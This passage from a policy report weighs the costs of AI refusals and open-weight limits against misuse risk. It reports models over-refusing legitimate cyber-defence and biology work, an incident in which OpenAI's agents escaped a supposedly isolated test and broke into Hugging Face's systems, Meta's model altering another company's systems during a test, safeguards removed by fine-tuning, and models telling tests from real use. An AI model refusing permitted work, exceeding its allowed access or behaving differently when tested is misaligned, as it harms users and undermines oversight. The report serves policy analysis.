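| Malware analysis | Working out what a malicious program does | 34.3% |
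| Vulnerability assessment | Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Incident response | Investigating and repairing a break-in | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | Reading records of activity | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Refusals were also more common when students said they were authorised (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed this claim from the requests but kept the technical content, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because people who write jailbreaks make them too. This is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be on the defending team, but it leaves honest defenders with no way to prove their role within the conversation.

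A careful person might also have refused some of these requests. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network every five seconds. The student wanted it for training, but an attacker would ask for the same thing.

The percentages are probably too high. Human judges checked 200 of the answers and found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. That sample can't have been typical, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so nobody can use it to correct the overall figure precisely. The models are also two years old. Most importantly, the paper does not report whether the teams that met more refusals lost more often. The study is good evidence that refusals are concentrated in the work defenders most need help with, but it does not measure how many break-ins result.

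### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A real break-in in July 2026 shows more clearly how restrictions can hinder legitimate users. An AI agent got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. The security team wanted AI models to go through the log of the attacker's actions, which had more than 17,000 entries and was full of attack commands and malicious code. The team first sent it to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' filters blocked it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

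The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. The team finished in hours work that it says would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. The filters on public models therefore hindered the victim without restraining the intruders.

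This is a single incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its conclusion was modest, though. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The refusals did the company little harm because a good open model was available. Without one, its staff would have spent days on the log, still unsure what the intruder had taken. A smaller company with no spare servers and nobody who knows how to run such a model would have been in that position even with the open model available.

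GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face's investigators because it did not refuse, which is also why it worried SaferAI's testers. A rule that made every open model refuse such material would have stopped the investigators too.

### Refusals to biologists

In these studies, biology filters produce more false refusals than cyber filters, but how many depends heavily on what the biologist asks for. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The versions have nearly the same wording and differ only in the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated germ or toxin. Across 19 models, the refusal rate for the harmless versions was 20%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 91.5%.

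Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much less refusal of harmless questions in *BioTIER*. They put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models, and most of the models answered more than 98% of them. The exceptions were chiefly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, and the questions they refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. Comparing the two studies model by model shows how much the measured refusal rate depends on the test.

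| Model | Harmless questions refused, Marshall and colleagues | Harmless design tasks refused, Weidener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 58% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | About 2% or less | 92% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3% |

Many of the questions in the left column call for an explanation, while the tasks in the right column require a working plan. The models seem to respond very differently to the two, so a student revising for an exam will rarely notice the filters, but a protein engineer may run into them often. The gap for Kimi K2.6 is so large that how each team accessed the model may also have contributed.

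Agents that carry out whole tasks are affected even more, because one refusal can stop the entire job. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. A routine task might be to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, much as antivenom developers do. A dangerous one might be to explain how to produce a protein that, on inspection of the attached file, turns out to be a toxin. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often.

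Most of those refusals came from filters that act before the model has read the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The researchers chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and do not claim that an ideal system would accept every one, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary laboratory work is refused. But a filter that blocks the antivenom task and allows the toxin task burdens honest users without providing much protection.

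It seems possible to refuse fewer harmless requests without accepting more dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 both refused them every time, but Grok refused only 3% of the harmless tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Opus 4.5 had refused 33% of the harmless tasks, and both Opus versions refused every task in the most dangerous group. For the necessity step, this is close to a textbook example of a milder measure that works as well. The example would be stronger if the test had included people trying hard to get round the safeguards, since a developer may accept extra false refusals to stop them.

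*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a specialised tool for screening genome-editing plans. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so its false refusal rate is probably about 1% or lower. However, the plans all followed fixed templates, and the result does not measure how many dangerous plans the tool catches.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has been unusually open about refusing honest users on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company set the model's filters to block requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only clearly safe ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. It blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It has since loosened those filters, which cut wrongly blocked biology requests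 by about 85%, according to a news summary, *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards to Reduce False Refusals*. Fable 5.1 also blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says it still blocks some.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it averages over all users. If one session in 25 were about biology and the filter blocked every one of them, the average would be only 4%, even though no biologist could use the model for work.

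Developers can't easily publish an accurate false refusal rate, because they don't know which blocked users meant harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, compares them partly by how much live traffic they refuse in the first week. This is a fair substitute as long as nearly all users mean no harm.

### Why a small error rate blocks so many people

False refusals are also numerous because nearly all users are honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives 10 million benign requests and 1,000 malicious ones. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the benign ones, which would be excellent performance by the standards of the studies above. It stops 900 malicious requests and refuses 100,000 legitimate ones, or about 111 for each malicious request stopped.

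Improving the catch rate hardly changes this ratio. A filter that caught 99% of malicious requests would still refuse 101 legitimate ones for every malicious one it stopped. Cutting the false refusal rate to 0.1% instead would lower the number to 11. Ten times as many malicious requests would have the same effect, so a filter makes more sense on a narrow topic that attracts misusers than on everything people ask.

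Refusing 111 legitimate requests for every malicious one stopped may still be proportionate. If each false refusal wastes two dollars of a user's time, stopping one malicious request costs $222. If half of the people behind the blocked malicious requests get the answer from an open model instead, the cost per misuse prevented doubles to $444. That might be too much to spend on preventing a badly written phishing email, but it is very little for preventing a serious attack on a hospital.

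The effect of refusals also depends on who receives them. One refusal each for 100,000 people would be a minor nuisance for most, but the same 100,000 refusals spread over 2,000 researchers would mean 50 each. The studies of defenders and biologists suggest that real refusals are closer to the second pattern, because filters react to the vocabulary of particular professions.

### Delays, forms, weaker answers and exclusion

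Refusal counts don't measure how much each refused user loses, which may be anything from a minute to a career's worth of use. Some limits only delay people, and a day's wait for approval is trivial for someone writing a review article but serious for a team with an intruder in its network.

An identity check takes a little time from every user, once. If it took half an hour, the 9,990 honest people in the earlier example who use a model to look for software flaws would spend about 5,000 hours on it in total. If the developer instead required no check but excluded one in twenty of them, and the model would have saved each excluded person ten hours a month, those 500 people would together lose about 5,000 hours every month.

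Forms can exclude people without the right paperwork. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a doctoral student in immunology complains that ChatGPT would not proofread a finished manuscript. The student had tried to register for access and reports that it did not help an individual researcher. This is one person's account, and how well such schemes work depends on their design. But a programme that takes applications from institutions will tend to miss students, freelancers and people between jobs.

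A developer can also give a weaker answer, as when Fable 5's filters send a request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The loss can be modest. On a test of computer tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter safeguards for approved users, according to Logan Kelly, writing on the site of the software vendor Waxell. The loss was much greater on a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing, probably because many questions got no useful answer.

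### What users lose without open weights

A ban on publishing a model's weights prevents all users from running it themselves, though a hosted version may remain available. How much they lose depends on how well the hosted version substitutes for the weights.

The most visible cost is price. At the prices AISI paid for its long simulated attack, a company that tested its own network a hundred times would spend about $8,500 with Claude or $119 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model may miss more. But hosted models get cheaper quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024. Users who can wait may therefore get much of the saving without open weights.

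Waiting does not help users who need privacy or control. Hugging Face kept its stolen credentials in-house only because it could run the model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend open-weight models as one hedge against such a loss of access.

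Hosted models also change without notice, while a downloaded model stays the same until its owner alters it. This matters to researchers who need to repeat an experiment. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, three had substantially changed how they responded to risky biology prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12.

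Open weights also give users an alternative when a provider's model refuses them. Marshall and colleagues regard the variety of refusal policies as a loophole, because a malicious person can try models until one answers, and they want a common minimum standard. The most permissive open model in their test answered 95% of the dangerous or sensitive prompts. But the same variety lets honest users get around an overcautious provider, so a common standard would help them only if it also required models to answer harmless questions. The benchmark from Marshall and colleagues does measure whether models answer such questions.

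There is no good basis for putting a single dollar value on the cost to legitimate users. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, but models are free to download, so the count shows popularity, not how much worse off users would be without them. A useful estimate would be based on what each user would use instead. It would be low for a hobbyist with a chatbot subscription and high for a hospital that may not send records off-site.

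### Poorer countries

The substitutes are worst where computing is scarce. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 regions with these chips, and all other countries combined had 52. Where there are none, institutions mostly choose between running a small model on ordinary servers and sending their data abroad to a hosted model. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) adds that paid APIs put leading models beyond the reach of many poorly funded institutions.

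Few of these countries could train a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski put the annual growth in the cost of training a leading model at two to three and a half times. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, poorer countries will become more dependent on foreign providers, and people will move to unofficial tools that nobody monitors.

His evidence for the move to unofficial tools is indirect, and includes chip smuggling and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner. In the survey, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff used AI tools the employer had banned. Those workers were evading an office rule, whereas a hospital in a poor country may lack the staff and machines to evade a national one.

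The argument is also stronger for some models than for others. The institutions Gomes describes use small models on ordinary servers, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for those servers. A limit on only the largest open models would have little direct effect on these institutions, though they would lose the cheap hosting that other companies can offer once weights are public, and any smaller models that developers derive from the large ones. A limit on every open model that knows much virology would affect them immediately.

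Poorer countries would also suffer badly from the misuse that such limits aim to prevent, since outbreaks do more damage where hospitals are weak. But some of their researchers are trying to prevent outbreaks. After Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria and the government called for vaccine research, one scientist who responded tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with the design. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, the scientist calls the safeguards important but asks what happens when they also hold back work meant to prevent disease.

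## Would narrower limits on open weights work as well?

A government that fears misuse of open-weight models could forbid developers to publish them. This is the heaviest limit available, because it also denies the weights to everyone who would have used them well. Under the necessity step, the government must first consider lighter measures that would serve the same aim in a real and substantial way. Several exist, and which ones work depends a good deal on whether the danger is a computer break-in or a pathogen.

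### Punishing misuse

The least restrictive option is to put no limits on the models and prosecute people who use them to do harm. Honest users lose nothing, and laws against hacking and murder already exist.

This approach has a poor record with open models. Casper and colleagues note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, although making it is a crime in many countries. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Police in any one of those countries would need help from other countries to find the attackers.

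Better forensic tools would make prosecution a little easier. Developers can hide a watermark in a model's weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which base model an altered version came from. Tse and colleagues think a determined person can defeat both techniques with some effort. Even when the techniques work, they identify the model, not the person who ran it. Punishment after an epidemic has begun comes too late for the victims, so for biological threats a government needs measures that take effect earlier.

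### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a pathogen needs physical material as well as instructions. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies or make it on a benchtop machine. The companies can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. These checks can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model, if any, gave the advice, so switching models doesn't help the attacker avoid them.

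Until recently such checks were voluntary in the United States. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report by the journal *Science* on a government policy issued on 5 November 2026. The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

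The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover researchers without federal money, and suppliers need only screen sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a malicious buyer could spread short orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new machines, and that there are ways to alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. The standards agency that has to make the policy work has not received enough money to do so.

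Some of these gaps can be fixed without restricting AI. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the rules to all buyers, and that the text for such a law already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers would adopt it too.

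*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers would still get their material cheaply and easily. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would meet an effective check about 72% of the time. But an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would go to one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies to keep that information vague.

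Biology therefore has a lighter measure available, one that slightly burdens a few thousand laboratories rather than every user of AI. It isn't yet good enough to replace limits on models. Computer crime has no equivalent, because an attacker needs no material that a supplier could refuse to sell.

### Leaving dangerous abilities out of the model

Another approach is to publish the model without the dangerous knowledge. The safeguards most developers now add after training can be removed in minutes, as the stripped version of Llama showed. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model have done little better. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading "unlearning" techniques.

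Filtering the training data is more durable, because nobody can reactivate what the model never learned. Before training, the developer removes harmful documents, such as those on enhancing viruses. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist attempts to retrain them for harm far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but also removed many harmless documents.

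Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI's researchers found that one form of it was ineffective on gpt-oss. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field can build a durable safeguard, while removing a niche topic, or examples of a simple habit such as rudeness, does not. This complicates the necessity test, because narrower filters seem to achieve less.

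Filtering also limits only what the model learns in training. If a user pastes in the missing papers or connects the model to a search engine, it can still reason about that material. This lets a legitimate virologist recover much of what the filter removed, but also an attacker who knows which papers to look for. The filter is therefore most useful against novices, whom many biosecurity experts worry about most.

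A newer method, modular training, would avoid some of this loss. The developer trains the model so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate part, then leaves that part out of the published version. The developer could still run the complete model on its own servers for people it trusts. Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio have worked on the method together, but Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale. A government could fund this work but could not reasonably reject a model today for being trained without the method.

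Chinese companies have recently tried something similar with cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came within 64 days of the best closed models in general ability by Raschka's measure, so the reduction cannot have weakened its other abilities much. It matters more whether a skilled user could restore the cyber functions with some fine-tuning, and lower scores on the companies' own versions don't show whether that is possible.

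Like other limits on a single model, a filter does nothing about an attacker who switches to a model without one.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release the same weights later, or to fewer people at first. *Beyond the Binary* recommends this for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. It proposes access programmes like those of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give medical data to researchers who prove their credentials and meet security standards. Less trusted users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment on somebody else's servers from which they cannot copy it.

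Sandboxes matter because any copy of the weights could leak. Suppose each approved laboratory independently has a one in a thousand chance of letting a copy escape. With 20 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 1,000 it is about 63%, so a programme that large would probably have the same result as open release, only later.

For cyber abilities, a delay may achieve nearly everything a ban would. Open models trail closed ones by about six or seven months on cyber tasks. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in seven months, a permanent ban on releasing one company's weights keeps that ability from attackers for only seven months. A seven-month delay would do the same and let honest users have the model afterwards. Unless a government can also stop the rivals, the permanent ban is hard to justify as necessary.

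The argument is weaker for biology, where some defences take years to build. A government might reasonably want to hold a dangerous model back until those defences are ready, though it would still face the problem of rivals.

### Mandatory testing

Mandatory testing would require developers to let someone examine a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. The burden would fall mainly on developers, through staff time and delay. Users would get the model a little later if it passed.

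An open model has to be tested differently from a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it with the safeguards in place, because its users will face them too. Tse and colleagues argue that testers of an open model should measure what a skilled team could get it to do after fine-tuning. They would also set the danger threshold at a lower level of ability for open models, since the developer can't check customers or cut off their access later.

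Their framework then sorts models into zones. Under it, developers would release green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of red-zone models. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the method or the form of release changes materially. The framework is close to what the necessity step requires, because the limits get stricter only as the measured danger increases.

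Tests can miss a dangerous ability, however, and Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing an open model before release is practical, since AISI and CAISI did so with Kimi K3. But Moonshot still published the weights, and testing prevents misuse only if a bad result leads to action.

### The July 2026 dispute

In the summer of 2026, it was publicly disputed whether governments should treat open models differently. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions to retaliate for alleged "adversarial distillation", the unauthorized training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones.

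On 24 July a group of companies answered with an open letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter says that being closed does not make a model safe, because outsiders can breach it and may be unable to see when it fails. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards. It also defends distillation as an ordinary technique and asks policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

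Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's own position. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, from any country, with weaker models exempt. He also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

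Neither side wants to ban open models as a category. Amodei rejects the letter's view that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it would help attackers more, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company supports the letter on cyber defence, but the ease of removing safeguards supports Amodei.

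He wants pre-release tests to settle such questions, but they can do so only in part. A test can show that a model builds working attacks, but not whether defenders will use the same ability faster than attackers, because that depends on who downloads the model and how quickly companies install patches.

Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's proposal would also apply to his own company's models, which makes it harder to dismiss as protectionism, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one.

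### Duties on hosting platforms, and bans on models that fail

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a class is "a terrible idea". But he wants them to face the same reviews as closed models, with a ban on any model that fails. He objects that the voluntary US safety review apparently leaves open models out. He sees no sense in reviewing Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a test, but not its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish.

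One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat closed models' safeguards. That is true, but it is a weak reply because a closed model's developer can notice and respond. It is better to test open models with their safeguards already removed.

Enforcement is the harder objection. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, although some people break those laws.

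He also thinks the weights would be harder to get than Peng assumes. An attacker has to download the model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The government could require platforms to remove a banned model and cloud companies to refuse to run it. Tse and colleagues likewise think that once weights are public, the main places left for customer checks and monitoring are platforms and the companies that run models for others.

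The largest models are big enough that limits could apply to the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. Stored at four bits each, Kimi K3's parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, the memory of some 58 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, so most people who wanted to run it would have to rent machines. But a duty on cloud companies to check what their customers run would also require them to look into the work of hospitals and banks that chose open weights for privacy. A duty to take down one named file burdens far fewer people.

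The gun comparison fails in one respect, because a smuggler has to make or carry every gun, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. Platforms also lose track of altered copies, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real gap and wants cooperation with China to close it. He suggests that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling any model there. Without such cooperation, a ban after publication can only make access harder. A ban on publishing a model that has just failed a test can do more, because no copies are circulating yet, but it binds only developers the government can regulate.

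### Which models should a rule cover?

All of these measures except punishment and DNA screening need a rule for choosing which models to cover. A rule can be overinclusive, burdening models that pose little danger, or underinclusive, missing dangerous ones. Governments like thresholds they can check without running the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it. China's draft export rules of October 2026 contain three thresholds, which makes them a useful test.

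According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed to require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of large models that meet any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a further condition, training on "important data", a class of information whose leak could endanger national security.

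| Criterion | Less dangerous models it covers | Dangerous models it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Any large model without dangerous abilities | Every Chinese model released by 20 October 2026, including GLM-5.3 |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, which took over no targets in the Chrome test | GLM-5.3, which did so in 12% of attempts |
| World top ten | A model that ranks high only for usage or efficiency | The eleventh-best model, however capable |
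| Chinese origin | Every small Chinese model | American and European open models |
| Tested ability | Models whose test results do not carry over to real attacks | Models whose dangers the tests fail to bring out |

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 US executive order and reappeared in California law and in a US export rule of January 2025. The export rule controlled the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* explains, and the government withdrew it four months later. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

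American models can fall below the threshold too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his essay. A threshold meant for the most capable models would thus have missed some of them. Developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, and distillation lets one company build on training another has already done.

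Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general ability, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. o3 gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure.

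A **parameter count** limit would cover China's leading models better than a compute limit. Many of them use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model works on any one task, so they take less computing to train than their size suggests. But developers choose a model's size, and ChinaTalk points out that a company could publish one just under 2 trillion parameters, and that the draft gave companies a reason to rush out larger models before it took effect.

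**Leaderboard rank** is relative to other models, so the government need not keep revising the threshold as models improve. But a top-ten rule always covers ten models, however many are dangerous. Under the Chinese draft, a model may qualify by ranking highly for usage, training efficiency or even safety. Ranking organisations also produce different lists, and the draft does not specify which organisation's list to use.

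**Country of origin** is the easiest criterion to apply but the worst match for the danger. A Chinese model gives an attacker nothing that an equally capable American one would not. Origin would matter if a government wanted to keep its own agencies from depending on a rival state's software, but that aim does not justify stopping a biology student from using Qwen.

**Tested ability** fits the aim best because it measures something close to the danger. Its drawback is that a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule covers it, and Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. A sensible rule would use a simple measure to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which to limit. The first measure can be quite crude, because wrongly sending 20 harmless models to a two-week test would make their users wait two weeks, whereas a ban based on the same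 measure would take those models away.

A compute threshold of 10^25 could serve as that first filter for now, since the largest Chinese models exceed it, but officials would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. A threshold based on general benchmark scores may last longer, because developers want high scores and few will deliberately hide ability, at least until a high score brings a burden. Kaplan favours such benchmarks over loss, and also supports placing outside auditors inside companies and directly testing whether models can evade monitoring.

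### What became of China's draft

The Chinese rules are not final. The public consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still describes them as a proposal. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before making them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

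The draft is milder towards open models than its thresholds suggest. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that it does not cover technology that is already public or models that foreigners use through an API or website. Companies that want to publish new weights would get automatic licences, which *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the state newspaper Global Times, describes as "immediate approval upon filing". If officials apply the rule that way, it will record who released what without preventing the release, much like Mill's register of poison sales. The outright prohibitions are narrower, and one covers AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

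Companies have nevertheless become more careful than the draft would require. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, in addition to the cuts that Tencent and Moonshot made to cyber abilities. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, and Z.AI had staged the release of GLM-5.3 before the draft appeared. Still, a government's power to refuse licences may influence companies even when it isn't used. An estimate of the draft's burden should therefore include models that companies decide not to publish, even though no official banned them.

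If China held back its most dangerous open models, the case for American limits would be stronger, because attackers could no longer download a better Chinese model instead.

### The bills before the US Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government power over frontier models, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

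The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least burdensome of the three for developers. But a company would be less able to predict what might lead the regulator to block its model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights better than a later order, since nobody can recall copies once the weights are released. It also makes every covered developer wait, including those whose models turn out to be harmless, so its proportionality depends heavily on which models count as advanced and how quickly officials decide.

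The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's network by itself, but as worded, it would not obviously cover a criminal who downloads a model and uses it exactly as intended, which is people's main worry about open weights.

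Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by about six months, by then anyone will be able to download models as capable as the closed ones released a year from now.

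## Is access for verified users a proportionate alternative?

Instead of refusing everyone, a developer can offer trusted access, which lifts some limits for users it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both set up such programmes for computer security in the first half of 2026. The programmes' rules are the best evidence so far on whether checking users burdens honest ones less than refusing everyone does.

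### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers users get at different levels of access. In its example, a user wants a working attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Security staff need such an attack to check that a repair works, but a criminal could use the same code against websites that have not installed the repair.

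If a user with ordinary access asks GPT-5.5 to write a cyberattack, a filter flags the chat, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a program that checks which software version a site runs. For a user whom OpenAI has verified, the same model writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it declines to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, will also prepare an attack on a live website. OpenAI first offered this version only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

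The middle tier mostly relaxes the filters, while the top tier provides a different model. OpenAI named them Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting round a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with standard access and 2% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, answered 95%. OpenAI chose especially hard requests, so these figures are a poor guide to the everyday defence that Blue is meant for. But Blue is almost the same as no access for penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with their permission.

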